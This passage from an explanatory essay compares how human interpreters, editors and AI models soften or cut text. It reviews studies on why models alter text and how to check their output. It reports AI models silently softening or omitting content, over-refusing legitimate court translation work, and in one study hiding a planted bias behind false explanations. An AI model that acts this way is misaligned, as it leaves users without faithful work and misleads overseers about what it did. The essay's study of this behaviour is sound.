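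Hale also studied 1,379 answers in 17 Australian cases. The interpreters' English had more hesitations and grammatical errors than the witnesses' Spanish, but fewer repetitions, fillers and hedges. Some interpreters consistently made witnesses sound more confident, some made them sound less confident, and others did both. The interpreters' changes thus went in both directions, whereas GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases rarely made an insult worse.

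In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting*, a review of Hale's book on these cases, Angermeyer (2005) objected that she ran no tests of statistical significance and that nothing in the book supported extending the results to every pair of languages. He also described a finding closer to softening, that interpreters sometimes left out challenging or "inappropriate" parts of a witness's answer, which helped the lawyer stay in control.

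Faithful interpreting may still be possible. Hale prepared an English version of some Spanish testimony that copied the witnesses' style as closely as she could, including the hesitations. English speakers who heard it rated the witnesses almost exactly as Spanish speakers had rated the originals. A polished version received better ratings than the Spanish originals. Angermeyer doubts that interpreters should imitate a witness's style this closely, because listeners judge ways of speaking partly by prejudice. But polishing only interpreted testimony would be unfair to English-speaking witnesses.

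Untrained interpreters may soften much more. In an example Hale takes from other researchers, a daughter interprets for her father in a negotiation. He tells her in Italian to tell the other man he's an idiot, and she says, "My father won't accept your offer." Her father notices and tells her off, which the furniture shop manager couldn't have done.

### Conferences and hospitals

Conference interpreters have more freedom than court interpreters to tidy up a speech. Their clients often expect them to leave out false starts and hesitations, which court interpreters have to keep. They may also leave out offensive remarks. *Can professional interpreters truly convey the speaker's sentiment?* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an event at which the host insulted a head of state and all the interpreters omitted the insults.

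Xu and colleagues consider this omission justified, because the host presumably didn't intend to insult a guest of honour. That may be right, but it depends on a guess about what the host wanted. They also describe an interpreter who tried to save a lawyer time by leaving out parts of a client's account that he considered irrelevant, to which the lawyer objected strongly. Both omissions were meant to help, but the second kept the lawyer from hearing everything his client had said.

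In a larger test, Xu and colleagues scored each sentence of 207 British and 207 Chinese speeches from the UN Security Council, along with their interpretations, as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The Chinese speeches averaged 0.36, and their English interpretations averaged 0.51. The British speeches also averaged 0.36, and their Chinese interpretations averaged 0.34.

The rise from 0.36 to 0.51 looks like softening, but the researchers warn that the scoring program may simply treat the two languages differently. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that interpreting makes a speech more positive by an amount *p* in either direction, and that the program scores English higher than Chinese by an amount *b*. Then:

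p + b = 0.15 and p − b = −0.02

This gives about 0.065 for *p* and 0.085 for *b*, so more than half of the apparent rise would come from the program. The two assumptions are crude, and the program agreed with human coders on only 66–80% of sentences. The result is at most weak evidence that these interpreters made speeches slightly more positive.

Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study* describes another comparison, between GPT-4o and UN interpreters on 16 Chinese speeches to the General Assembly from 2008 to 2023. The interpreters more often translated obligations as "should" or "need to", while GPT-4o relied more on "must", so the humans weakened the obligations more. This differs from Sun and colleagues' results for handover notes, perhaps because translation gives a model less reason to reword a requirement.

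GPT-4o also lost some of the speeches' rhetoric. It translated a line about working together like passengers in the same boat but dropped the boat image. The Lingnan researchers found that it reduced 52.63% of cultural metaphors to a literal meaning, though that percentage could represent as few as 10 of 19 cases.

Researchers studying interpretation in hospitals have mostly counted errors rather than measured softening. *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores et al., 2003) reports 396 errors in 13 recorded visits with Spanish-speaking families. About half were omissions, and the researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care.

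A larger follow-up covered 57 emergency visits in Massachusetts. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports 1,884 errors, 18% of them with potential consequences, compared with 63% in the earlier study. Both studies found a little over 30 errors per visit, so either the errors in the follow-up were less serious or the two studies judged seriousness differently. In the follow-up, the share of errors that were potentially harmful was lower for professional interpreters than for untrained stand-ins.

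### Cuts in a Chinese edition

Publishers' cuts are harder to study because somebody has to compare two long books in different languages. Streisand and colleagues built a program to do most of this work for Chinese editions of English books. It works as follows:

1. Google's translation service turns the Chinese edition back into English.
2. The program splits both English texts into paragraphs and turns each one into a list of numbers, as in the Singlish study.
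3. It calculates how similar each original paragraph is to each back-translated one, and rules out any pair that scores below a set threshold.
4. It pairs the paragraphs one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. It repeats the process inside each pair of paragraphs to match the sentences.
6. It marks original sentences without a partner as possible cuts and weak matches as possible alterations. A person then checks them.

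Suppose someone uses the program to compare the faithful translation of the furniture complaint with the version that was cut without notice. These similarity scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Sentence in the faithful version | Similarity to "…sent me the wrong table" | Similarity to "I want my money back by Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the third time you have sent me the wrong damn table." | 0.95 | 0.20 |
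| "Your driver lied to me about it." | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| "I want my money back by Friday." | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The program would match the first and last sentences, for a total of 1.95, and mark the accusation as a possible cut. It probably wouldn't flag the missing "damn", because 0.95 is a strong match. The method is much better at catching omissions than softening.

The program can also raise false alarms. A translator may split one English sentence into two Chinese ones, and the program can match only one of them. Streisand and colleagues suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity rises. Google's translation could also introduce errors, which is another reason for the human check.

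They demonstrated the program on one chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They counted five whole paragraphs and 31 sentences cut from the Chinese edition. A sentence was counted more than once if it covered several topics. The largest group, 14 sentences, concerned Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000. Others covered the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen Square massacre, and one was about book censorship.

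This is clear evidence of political cutting in that chapter, but it can't show how common such cuts are. The researchers also don't say how many cuts the program misses. They note that publishers often make the cuts themselves, because the rules are vague and the penalties can include losing the right to publish.

### The new Roald Dahl

In February 2023, the *Telegraph* compared recent editions of Roald Dahl's children's books with older ones. *Cancel culture claims author Roald Dahl with beloved books rewritten*, by Cumming, Buchanan and colleagues, reported hundreds of changes, including 59 in *The Witches*. Dahl had died in 1990. His publisher, Puffin, had revised the books with the Roald Dahl Story Company, which owns the rights, and with advice from the organisation Inclusive Minds.

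Many of the changes to Dahl's books simply softened the text. A "fat little brown mouse" became a "little brown mouse", and Miss Trunchbull's "great horsey face" became her "face". Others changed the meaning. Fortune (2023) reported that a witch "working as a cashier in a supermarket" might now be a top scientist instead. The tractors in *Fantastic Mr Fox* are still "murderous, brutal-looking monsters", but they are no longer black.

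In the new edition, the editors also added text. After the passage explaining that witches are bald under their wigs, they assure readers that women may wear wigs for plenty of other reasons and that there is nothing wrong with that, according to ThePrint. A reader would naturally take this for Dahl's own remark.

Readers did get a notice, but it was at the bottom of the copyright page, which few children read. It said that the book was old and that "we regularly review the language". Readers could learn from it that the wording might have changed, but not where.

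The company called the changes "small and carefully considered". Dahl had revised his own work, most famously by rewriting the Oompa-Loompas, who were African pygmies in the first edition of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The company could fairly point this out, but Dahl made that change himself, and he fought his American editor over individual words in *The Witches*, so his own revisions are poor evidence that he would have accepted the company's.

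Within a week of the *Telegraph*'s report, Puffin announced that it would publish 17 of the books with their earlier wording, as the Roald Dahl Classic Collection, alongside the revised editions. Parents could then choose between the two. A translator offers a similar choice by supplying both a literal version and a milder one.

### Which comparisons are fair

Human translators and editors also soften texts without notice, sometimes on a large scale, but it is usually possible to find out who did it. Puffin had to answer for its edits, and the *Succession* subtitlers could have explained theirs if anyone had asked. In one trial Berk-Seligson recorded, an interpreter declined to repeat a question because he had already translated it, and the lawyer told him to try again. Such checks work only if someone suspects a problem, as the Chinese editions show. People can also ask a chatbot about a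 change, but it may not be able to give the real reason.

The fairest comparisons give humans and AI the same source text and task, and score them the same way. Several AI studies meet this standard reasonably well, including those of the Indonesian subtitles and the 110 expressions that Netflix and Google Translate put into Arabic. In those two studies, though, only the subtitlers had to save space. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison of AI and expert summaries of the same medical articles is fairer, because both the AI and the experts had to shorten the text. In the essay study, the students' own revisions are a useful baseline, at least where the models received the same expert comments.

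The 77.9% of sexual phrases that kept their strength in *Succession* can't be compared directly with the 15.6% of taboo sentences that stayed taboo when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. Keeping a slur's force is harder in a paraphrase than in a translation, and one study rated phrases while the other rated whole sentences, on different scales. The gap therefore doesn't show that humans are five times as faithful as AI. The Arabic subtitles, in which professionals softened or cut all 110 expressions, are equally weak evidence that humans are less faithful.

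The court and hospital figures also don't apply to chatbots, because an interpreter who drops a tag question is listening, remembering and speaking under pressure, while a model has the whole text available. The browser summaries have no human counterpart.

Repeating a text word for word hardly needs a human baseline, because a competent typist would change almost nothing.

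## Why models alter text, and what reduces it

When a model softens a text, the cause must lie in how developers trained it, what the user asked for, or what other software surrounds it. Human translators often soften text for identifiable reasons that don't apply to a model, such as the lack of space for a subtitle or a publisher's fear of losing its licence. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling a model to keep the swearing in the furniture shop complaint may work if training has taught it to avoid swear words, but not if it never learned the Spanish ones.

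### Six possible causes

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the output.

| Possible cause | What it should produce |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Offensive passages change most, and nearly always become milder |
| A preference for polished, neutral prose | Everything flattens, including praise and harmless slang |
| Censored training data | Gaps on political subjects, larger in some languages than in others |
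| Misread instructions | Changes that depend on the wording of the request |
| Weak language skill | More changes in languages the model knows poorly, in both directions |
| Outside filters | Whole sentences or answers vanish, and the rest is intact |

Safety training explains the results of the slur experiment fairly well. GPT-4o-mini made taboo sentences much milder and rarely made an insult worse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested a related task, rewriting hateful posts inoffensively, and found that models refused more often when a post was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. But safety training doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini also made many casual, inoffensive sentences formal.

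A preference for polished prose would explain that. It could come from the ratings that developers use in training, if raters like tidy, even-tempered answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers some support. It measured how far models' writing differs in style from human writing, and a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to the human texts. It also compared a base version of GPT-3.5 with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version's informative writing was hardly different in style from the base version's, but its fiction was even further from human writing.

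The style that models push text toward may not be neutral, though. Summaries of product reviews and political articles did become more neutral in tone, but the edited student essays gained both positive and negative words. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the edited essays used more of the vocabulary of formal, logical argument. Perhaps models push each text toward the usual style of its genre, so that an essay becomes more like an opinion column and a furious article more like a news digest. This is only a guess, but it would fit both results.

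Filters are the easiest cause to recognise, because they can only block text, not reword it. The Chinese translation services that dropped political sentences are the clearest case, but Western systems have filters too. *MultiSlav* (2025), a paper on translating Slavic languages, reports 109 empty translations from GPT-3.5 (0.55%) and 23 from Google's PaLM 2 (0.12%). The researchers checked them all and found that the source sentences touched on subjects such as racial stereotypes, drugs and explosives. One of the models translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its filter blocked the Czech version.

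*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that safety training changes the same internal numbers that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can remove it like a filter to reveal a neutral model underneath. The base model wasn't neutral either, because its training text had slants. Training and filters can also work together. In DeepSeek-R1, some of the censorship is in the model itself and some is in filters around it.

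Weak language skill can look like caution. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major West African language, before its safety training in Hausa. The model refused every request, but a judge model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the Hausa model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. The main problem was that it couldn't write usable Hausa. GPT-4o-mini's polite Tamil may be a milder case of the same problem, as may the Urdu study, in which the weakest translator changed the most labels.

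### Editing words that models take differently

When someone asks a model to make a text "livelier" or "wittier", the model has to interpret that word. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, searched for words that affect a model's writing in ways people don't expect. They tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

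For each word, they had the model write a text with the word in the prompt. They then calculated which change inside the model would make that text more likely to follow from a prompt without the word, and averaged the result over 100 prompts:

e(w) = average of ∇ log p(text written with word w | prompt without w)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text, and ∇ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. If the results for two words point in nearly the same direction, the words affect the model in nearly the same way. Three people then judged whether they would expect one word to bring in the other. If all three found it unexpected, the researchers treated the pair as a possible misunderstanding.

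In a test of whether the misunderstanding showed up in practice, each model edited 100 of its own answers to ethical questions, once with the word and once without. GPT-4 compared the two edits. Llama's "humorous" edits were more demeaning than its ordinary ones 100% of the time. Mistral's "witty" edits were more harassing 78% of the time and more incendiary 97% of the time.

These striking examples came from a search for surprises, so they don't show how often editing words have unintended effects. GPT-4 might also call one version "more demeaning" than the other because of a little teasing. But it seems to have been a reasonable judge, since in a separate check it agreed with three human annotators in 97% of the cases where they were unanimous.

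These misreadings made the text harsher, so misreading instructions doesn't consistently soften text. A model that treats politeness as part of being professional could still soften a complaint when asked for a "professional" version. But a bare "translate this" has no adjective to misread, so misread instructions can't explain much of the softening in translations.

Instructions to rewrite text can also have more mundane side effects. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model asked to make a text less formal copied it out instead. After extra training, the model made the text less formal but also raised its reading level from 9.9 to 12.6, on a scale that roughly matches American school grades.

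### Training on censored text

A model may also omit something because its training text omits it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) tested this on seven Western models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Their method relies on Chinese having two scripts. People in mainland China, where the state heavily censors the internet, mostly write in simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. The researchers could therefore ask the same question in both scripts with identical words and grammar. If censored training data affects the answers, those in simplified characters should be closer to what Chinese censors allow.

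Such data almost certainly exists. The researchers looked for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules in Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages that developers often train models on, and found material from 325.

Researchers asked each model to "Tell me about" 582 keywords that Chinese censors block, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, ten times each in both simplified and traditional Chinese characters. They also asked about 491 random nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified characters covers their language, farming and festivals, and ends with a sentence about "some tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in traditional characters describes surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

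On sensitive subjects, six of the seven models gave more opinionated answers in traditional characters than in simplified ones, and the difference was statistically significant for four. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Baidu's encyclopedia, which must follow censorship rules, from Chinese Wikipedia. For four models, it labelled significantly more of the answers in simplified characters as censored.

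The results for random nouns weaken some of these findings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two of the four models with a significant opinion gap, also had one for these nouns, which censors have no reason to target. So did Llama 3.2, one of the four models with a significant gap on the classifier test. In these cases, the gap may partly reflect ordinary differences between mainland and Taiwanese writing. The Claude models showed the reverse pattern on the classifier test. The classifier labelled almost none of their simplified answers as censored, but a substantial share of their traditional ones.

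The refusals are even harder to interpret. The models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times against 7,850), though readers might expect the opposite. The researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of bias, which seems too loose a standard.

They acknowledge that they can't prove the cause without knowing what data the models were trained on. Still, they found far more evidence of bias on sensitive subjects than on the nouns, as their explanation predicts. Asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the bias in most models but didn't remove it.

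This evidence is only indirect for editing, translation and summarizing. A model has to supply the facts itself when it answers a question about the Uyghurs, but when it translates an article about the camps, the facts are in the source text. Censored training data could still affect which words it chooses or what it keeps in a summary. The stock phrase about Taiwan that DeepSeek inserted into a Wikipedia text could have come from such data, but training a model to follow the official line would produce the same phrase.

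### The same model with and without its refusals

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would need to test one model on the same texts before and after that training. No published study seems to have done this for softened paraphrases or translations, but a few come close.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. In two families of models, this gap grew with each further stage of training. It did not consistently grow with model size. In some cases, the model refused a question even though its internal probabilities matched the answers people had given, so it hadn't refused out of ignorance.

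*Safety Tax* (2025) gives an example closer to translation. After safety training, a model refused to give the Spanish for "the f-word" and offered to suggest more respectful ways for the user to express themselves. The model refused openly, so this isn't evidence of silent softening.

The closest test comes from Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries. The models often refuse or add warnings when given the court's criminal cases. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) selected 100 of the most severe extracts from public rulings, mostly about sexual offences, and produced versions in German, French, Italian and English. They then compared Llama 3.3 70B with a copy whose refusal behaviour they had removed.

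| Share of outputs | Original Llama | Copy without refusal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6.8% | 0% |
| Summaries with softened or missing explicit details | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| Translations with softened or missing explicit details | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The drop in softened summaries suggests that whatever makes Llama refuse requests also makes it soften text. The researchers read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the altered copy kept.

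The exact figures for softening are uncertain because they come from a single judge model, and the researchers' three judge models often disagreed about what counted as softened. The two versions of Llama also wrote summaries of different lengths. Removing a model's refusals isn't the same as undoing its safety training, so the comparison only partly tests whether that training causes softening.

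Almost none of the translated court rulings were altered, which is evidence against the view that safety training softens everything unpleasant. But court rulings describe terrible acts in sober language, so they contain little abuse or slang to tone down. A model may handle a judge's account of an assault quite differently from a slur.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also found that Llama refused to translate 13.6% of extracts into French but only 1.9% of the same extracts into German. They think developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. If so, a difference between two languages may not be caused by censored data or weak skill.

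### Whether any of it is deliberate

The people who run a service certainly intend some alterations. Somebody decided, for example, that Chinese translation apps should drop sentences about Tiananmen Square. It is much harder to tell whether a model ever plans to soften a text and hide the change, rather than choosing mild words out of trained habit.

The most direct evidence would be written reasoning in which the model objects to the text. For example, it might write that a customer's accusation is too harsh and that "miscommunication" would be better, then deliver the translation without noting the change. Qiu and colleagues found something similar in DeepSeek-R1's comments on Chinese topics. Its reasoning covered topics that its answers dropped, and these mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

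*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a more explicit case. In a test where models answered questions with misleading hints, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B planned in its reasoning not to tell the user outright that option D was false, "to avoid confusion". The paper treats this as direct evidence of planned suppression. Avoiding confusion is a fairly innocent purpose, but the user still doesn't learn that the model had found D false.

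Both studies used questions. No published test seems to compare a model's reasoning with its translation or summary of the same text, although one would be easy to run.

Comparing how a model handles harmful and harmless content can also help explain its changes. If it translates "your driver was late" at full strength but weakens "your driver lied", the accusation is triggering the change. Wuhrmann and colleagues found this pattern for refusals and warnings. They ranked 648 court extracts by severity, and models mostly refused or added warnings to summaries of the worst hundred or so. They didn't check whether silent softening followed the same pattern. Even if it did, that wouldn't prove intent, because a model with a limited vocabulary of Tamil insults would also make mistakes mainly on insults.

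Researchers can also ask the model about a change and see whether it denies making it. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 changes to business documents, it usually admitted them. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows that models can give false explanations. The researchers planted hostile thoughts about a famous man in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the model left him out of a list. When they asked why, it gave calm, academic reasons, while its reasoning included the line "But I can't reveal that irrational bias."

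The test is convincing because the researchers gave the model its motive and so knew the real cause. For the same reason, it shows that a model can hide a motive but not that models develop such motives unprompted. An ordinary denial is weaker evidence because a model may produce a plausible explanation without any access to what caused the change.

None of these studies looked for all three signs in the same softened text. Trained habits, filters and poor language skills can explain most of the findings without any plan, though the tests so far can't rule out a plan.

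### Prompts and examples

Asking the model to keep the register is the easiest remedy, but the measured effects are modest. Ge and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to preserve rudeness and gave it examples, but its Tamil translations of Singlish were still tame. Going from five examples to twenty raised the similarity between the Singlish and its translation only from 69.76 to 70.09 for Chinese and from 31.82 to 32.27 for Tamil. However, the measure responds mainly to topic, so it might have missed an improvement in tone. The paper also has no clean comparison with a prompt that contains no examples.

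The paper also reports a test of software that rewrites prompts automatically. It describes the results as marginal improvements, but the scores it lists, 60.3% to 62.1%, are lower than the 67.2% it gives for the original prompt.

In the Swiss court study, a one-sentence prompt telling Llama that it was an assistant at the Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals. A much longer prompt explained that the documents might be disturbing and told it to reproduce them "without refusing, omitting, softening, or adding warnings". This prompt mainly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Perhaps the description of disturbing material triggered some of the refusals it was meant to prevent. The researchers ran each prompt only once on 500 requests, and they didn't report the prompts' effect on softening.

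Briefly telling the model who needs the text and why is still worth trying. For the furniture complaint, the manager could write, "I handle complaints at this shop and need to know exactly what the customer said, including any insults."

### Changing the model

Developers can also train a model specifically for translation. In *Translate, then Detect*, this made a small Llama model refuse less often. The training also helped software find toxic comments in the translations for better-resourced languages, but it made detection worse for some languages with little training data. One possible reason is that a refusal mentioning hateful content can itself look toxic to a classifier, so the refusals may have accidentally helped detection.

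Removing a model's refusals altogether is effective but makes the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a standard test, the altered Llama complied with 55.5% of them, up from 14.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend this approach only for a court that runs the model on its own computers and controls who can use it.

Switching models is often simpler. On the same court extracts, Qwen3 32B never refused or added a warning, while Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added warnings to 26.5% of its translations. These rates don't measure softening, so anyone with a lot of text to translate should test a few models on their own material.

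### Checking the result

A user can require the model to list every change it makes. This remedy doesn't seem to have been tested, and the list may be incomplete because it comes from the same model that made the changes. For edits within one language, a program that compares the two versions is better because it marks every altered word. Most word processors include one.

Translations and summaries need a different kind of comparison, such as with a second version from another system. Edge's summaries of angry articles lost the anger much more often than Comet's did, so someone who read both would often have noticed a difference. But if both systems soften the same passage, comparing their versions won't reveal it.

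Running the same request a second time would expose some silent softening if it varies between runs as much as refusals and warnings do. When Wuhrmann and colleagues made every request three times, 18.9% of requests led to a refusal or warning at least once, but only 6.0% did so all three times.

A second model can also compare the source with the output. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) used one to check English social media posts translated into Polish, about 200 from each collection. The model, which counted softened tone as a minor fault, found no problems in 94.6% of the translations. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the model can recognise softening.

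Researchers often test such checkers by measuring how well several of them agree, using a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Percentage agreement can mislead when a fault is rare. If two judges each flag a random 1% of translations, they will agree on about 98% of them, but kappa will be 0.

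| What the checkers looked for | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Refusals in court translations and summaries | about 0.98 |
| Added warnings | 0.75–0.80 |
| Softened or missing details in summaries | 0.40 |
| Softened or missing details in translations | 0.05 |

The three judge models in the Swiss study agreed almost perfectly about obvious refusals but hardly at all about softened translations, which are the hardest for readers to notice. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), a model's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text was toxic matched a classifier's with a kappa of 0.72. Models may therefore be better at judging whether a text is offensive than whether its translation is less offensive.

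The user might catch more changes by asking the checker to quote each insult, accusation and demand in the source next to its counterpart in the translation, rather than asking whether the translation is faithful. If the translation left out "your driver lied to me", the blank space beside it would be hard to overlook.

### How many sentences to check

For important texts, a bilingual person should check at least some of the sentences. Suppose a model translates 1,000 sentences and alters 20 of them. A reviewer who checks 50 at random will miss all 20 about 35% of the time:

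950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 931/981 ≈ 0.35

If 20 of 1,000 sentences were altered and a reviewer checks 50 at random, the chance that she misses all 20 is the product of 20 fractions, one for each altered sentence. The first, 950/1000, is the chance that one particular altered sentence is among the 950 she doesn't read. The second is the chance that another is also unread, given that the first was, and so on. If she checks 150 sentences, the first fraction becomes 850/1000 and the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 4%, but on average she will find only three of them.

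If all 20 alterations are among 40 sensitive sentences, she can find every one by checking those 40, assuming she recognises each alteration. This is less work than checking 50 sentences at random and far more effective.

Sensitive sentences are hard to identify. Wuhrmann and colleagues searched more than 15,000 rulings with a public list of obscene, sexual and violent words and kept only long paragraphs, which left 648 extracts. Such a list would help with the swearing in the furniture complaint but not with "Your driver lied to me", which has no rude words. It would also miss a "must" that became a "should", so the reviewer should check for accusations, obligations, conditions and negatives as well.

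She can also check a random sample of the other sentences, in case her list is incomplete. Suppose 20 sentences were altered, ten among the 40 sensitive ones and ten among the other 960. Checking 50 of those 960 would miss all ten about 58% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the list is complete. But if she finds even one, she knows the list was too short.
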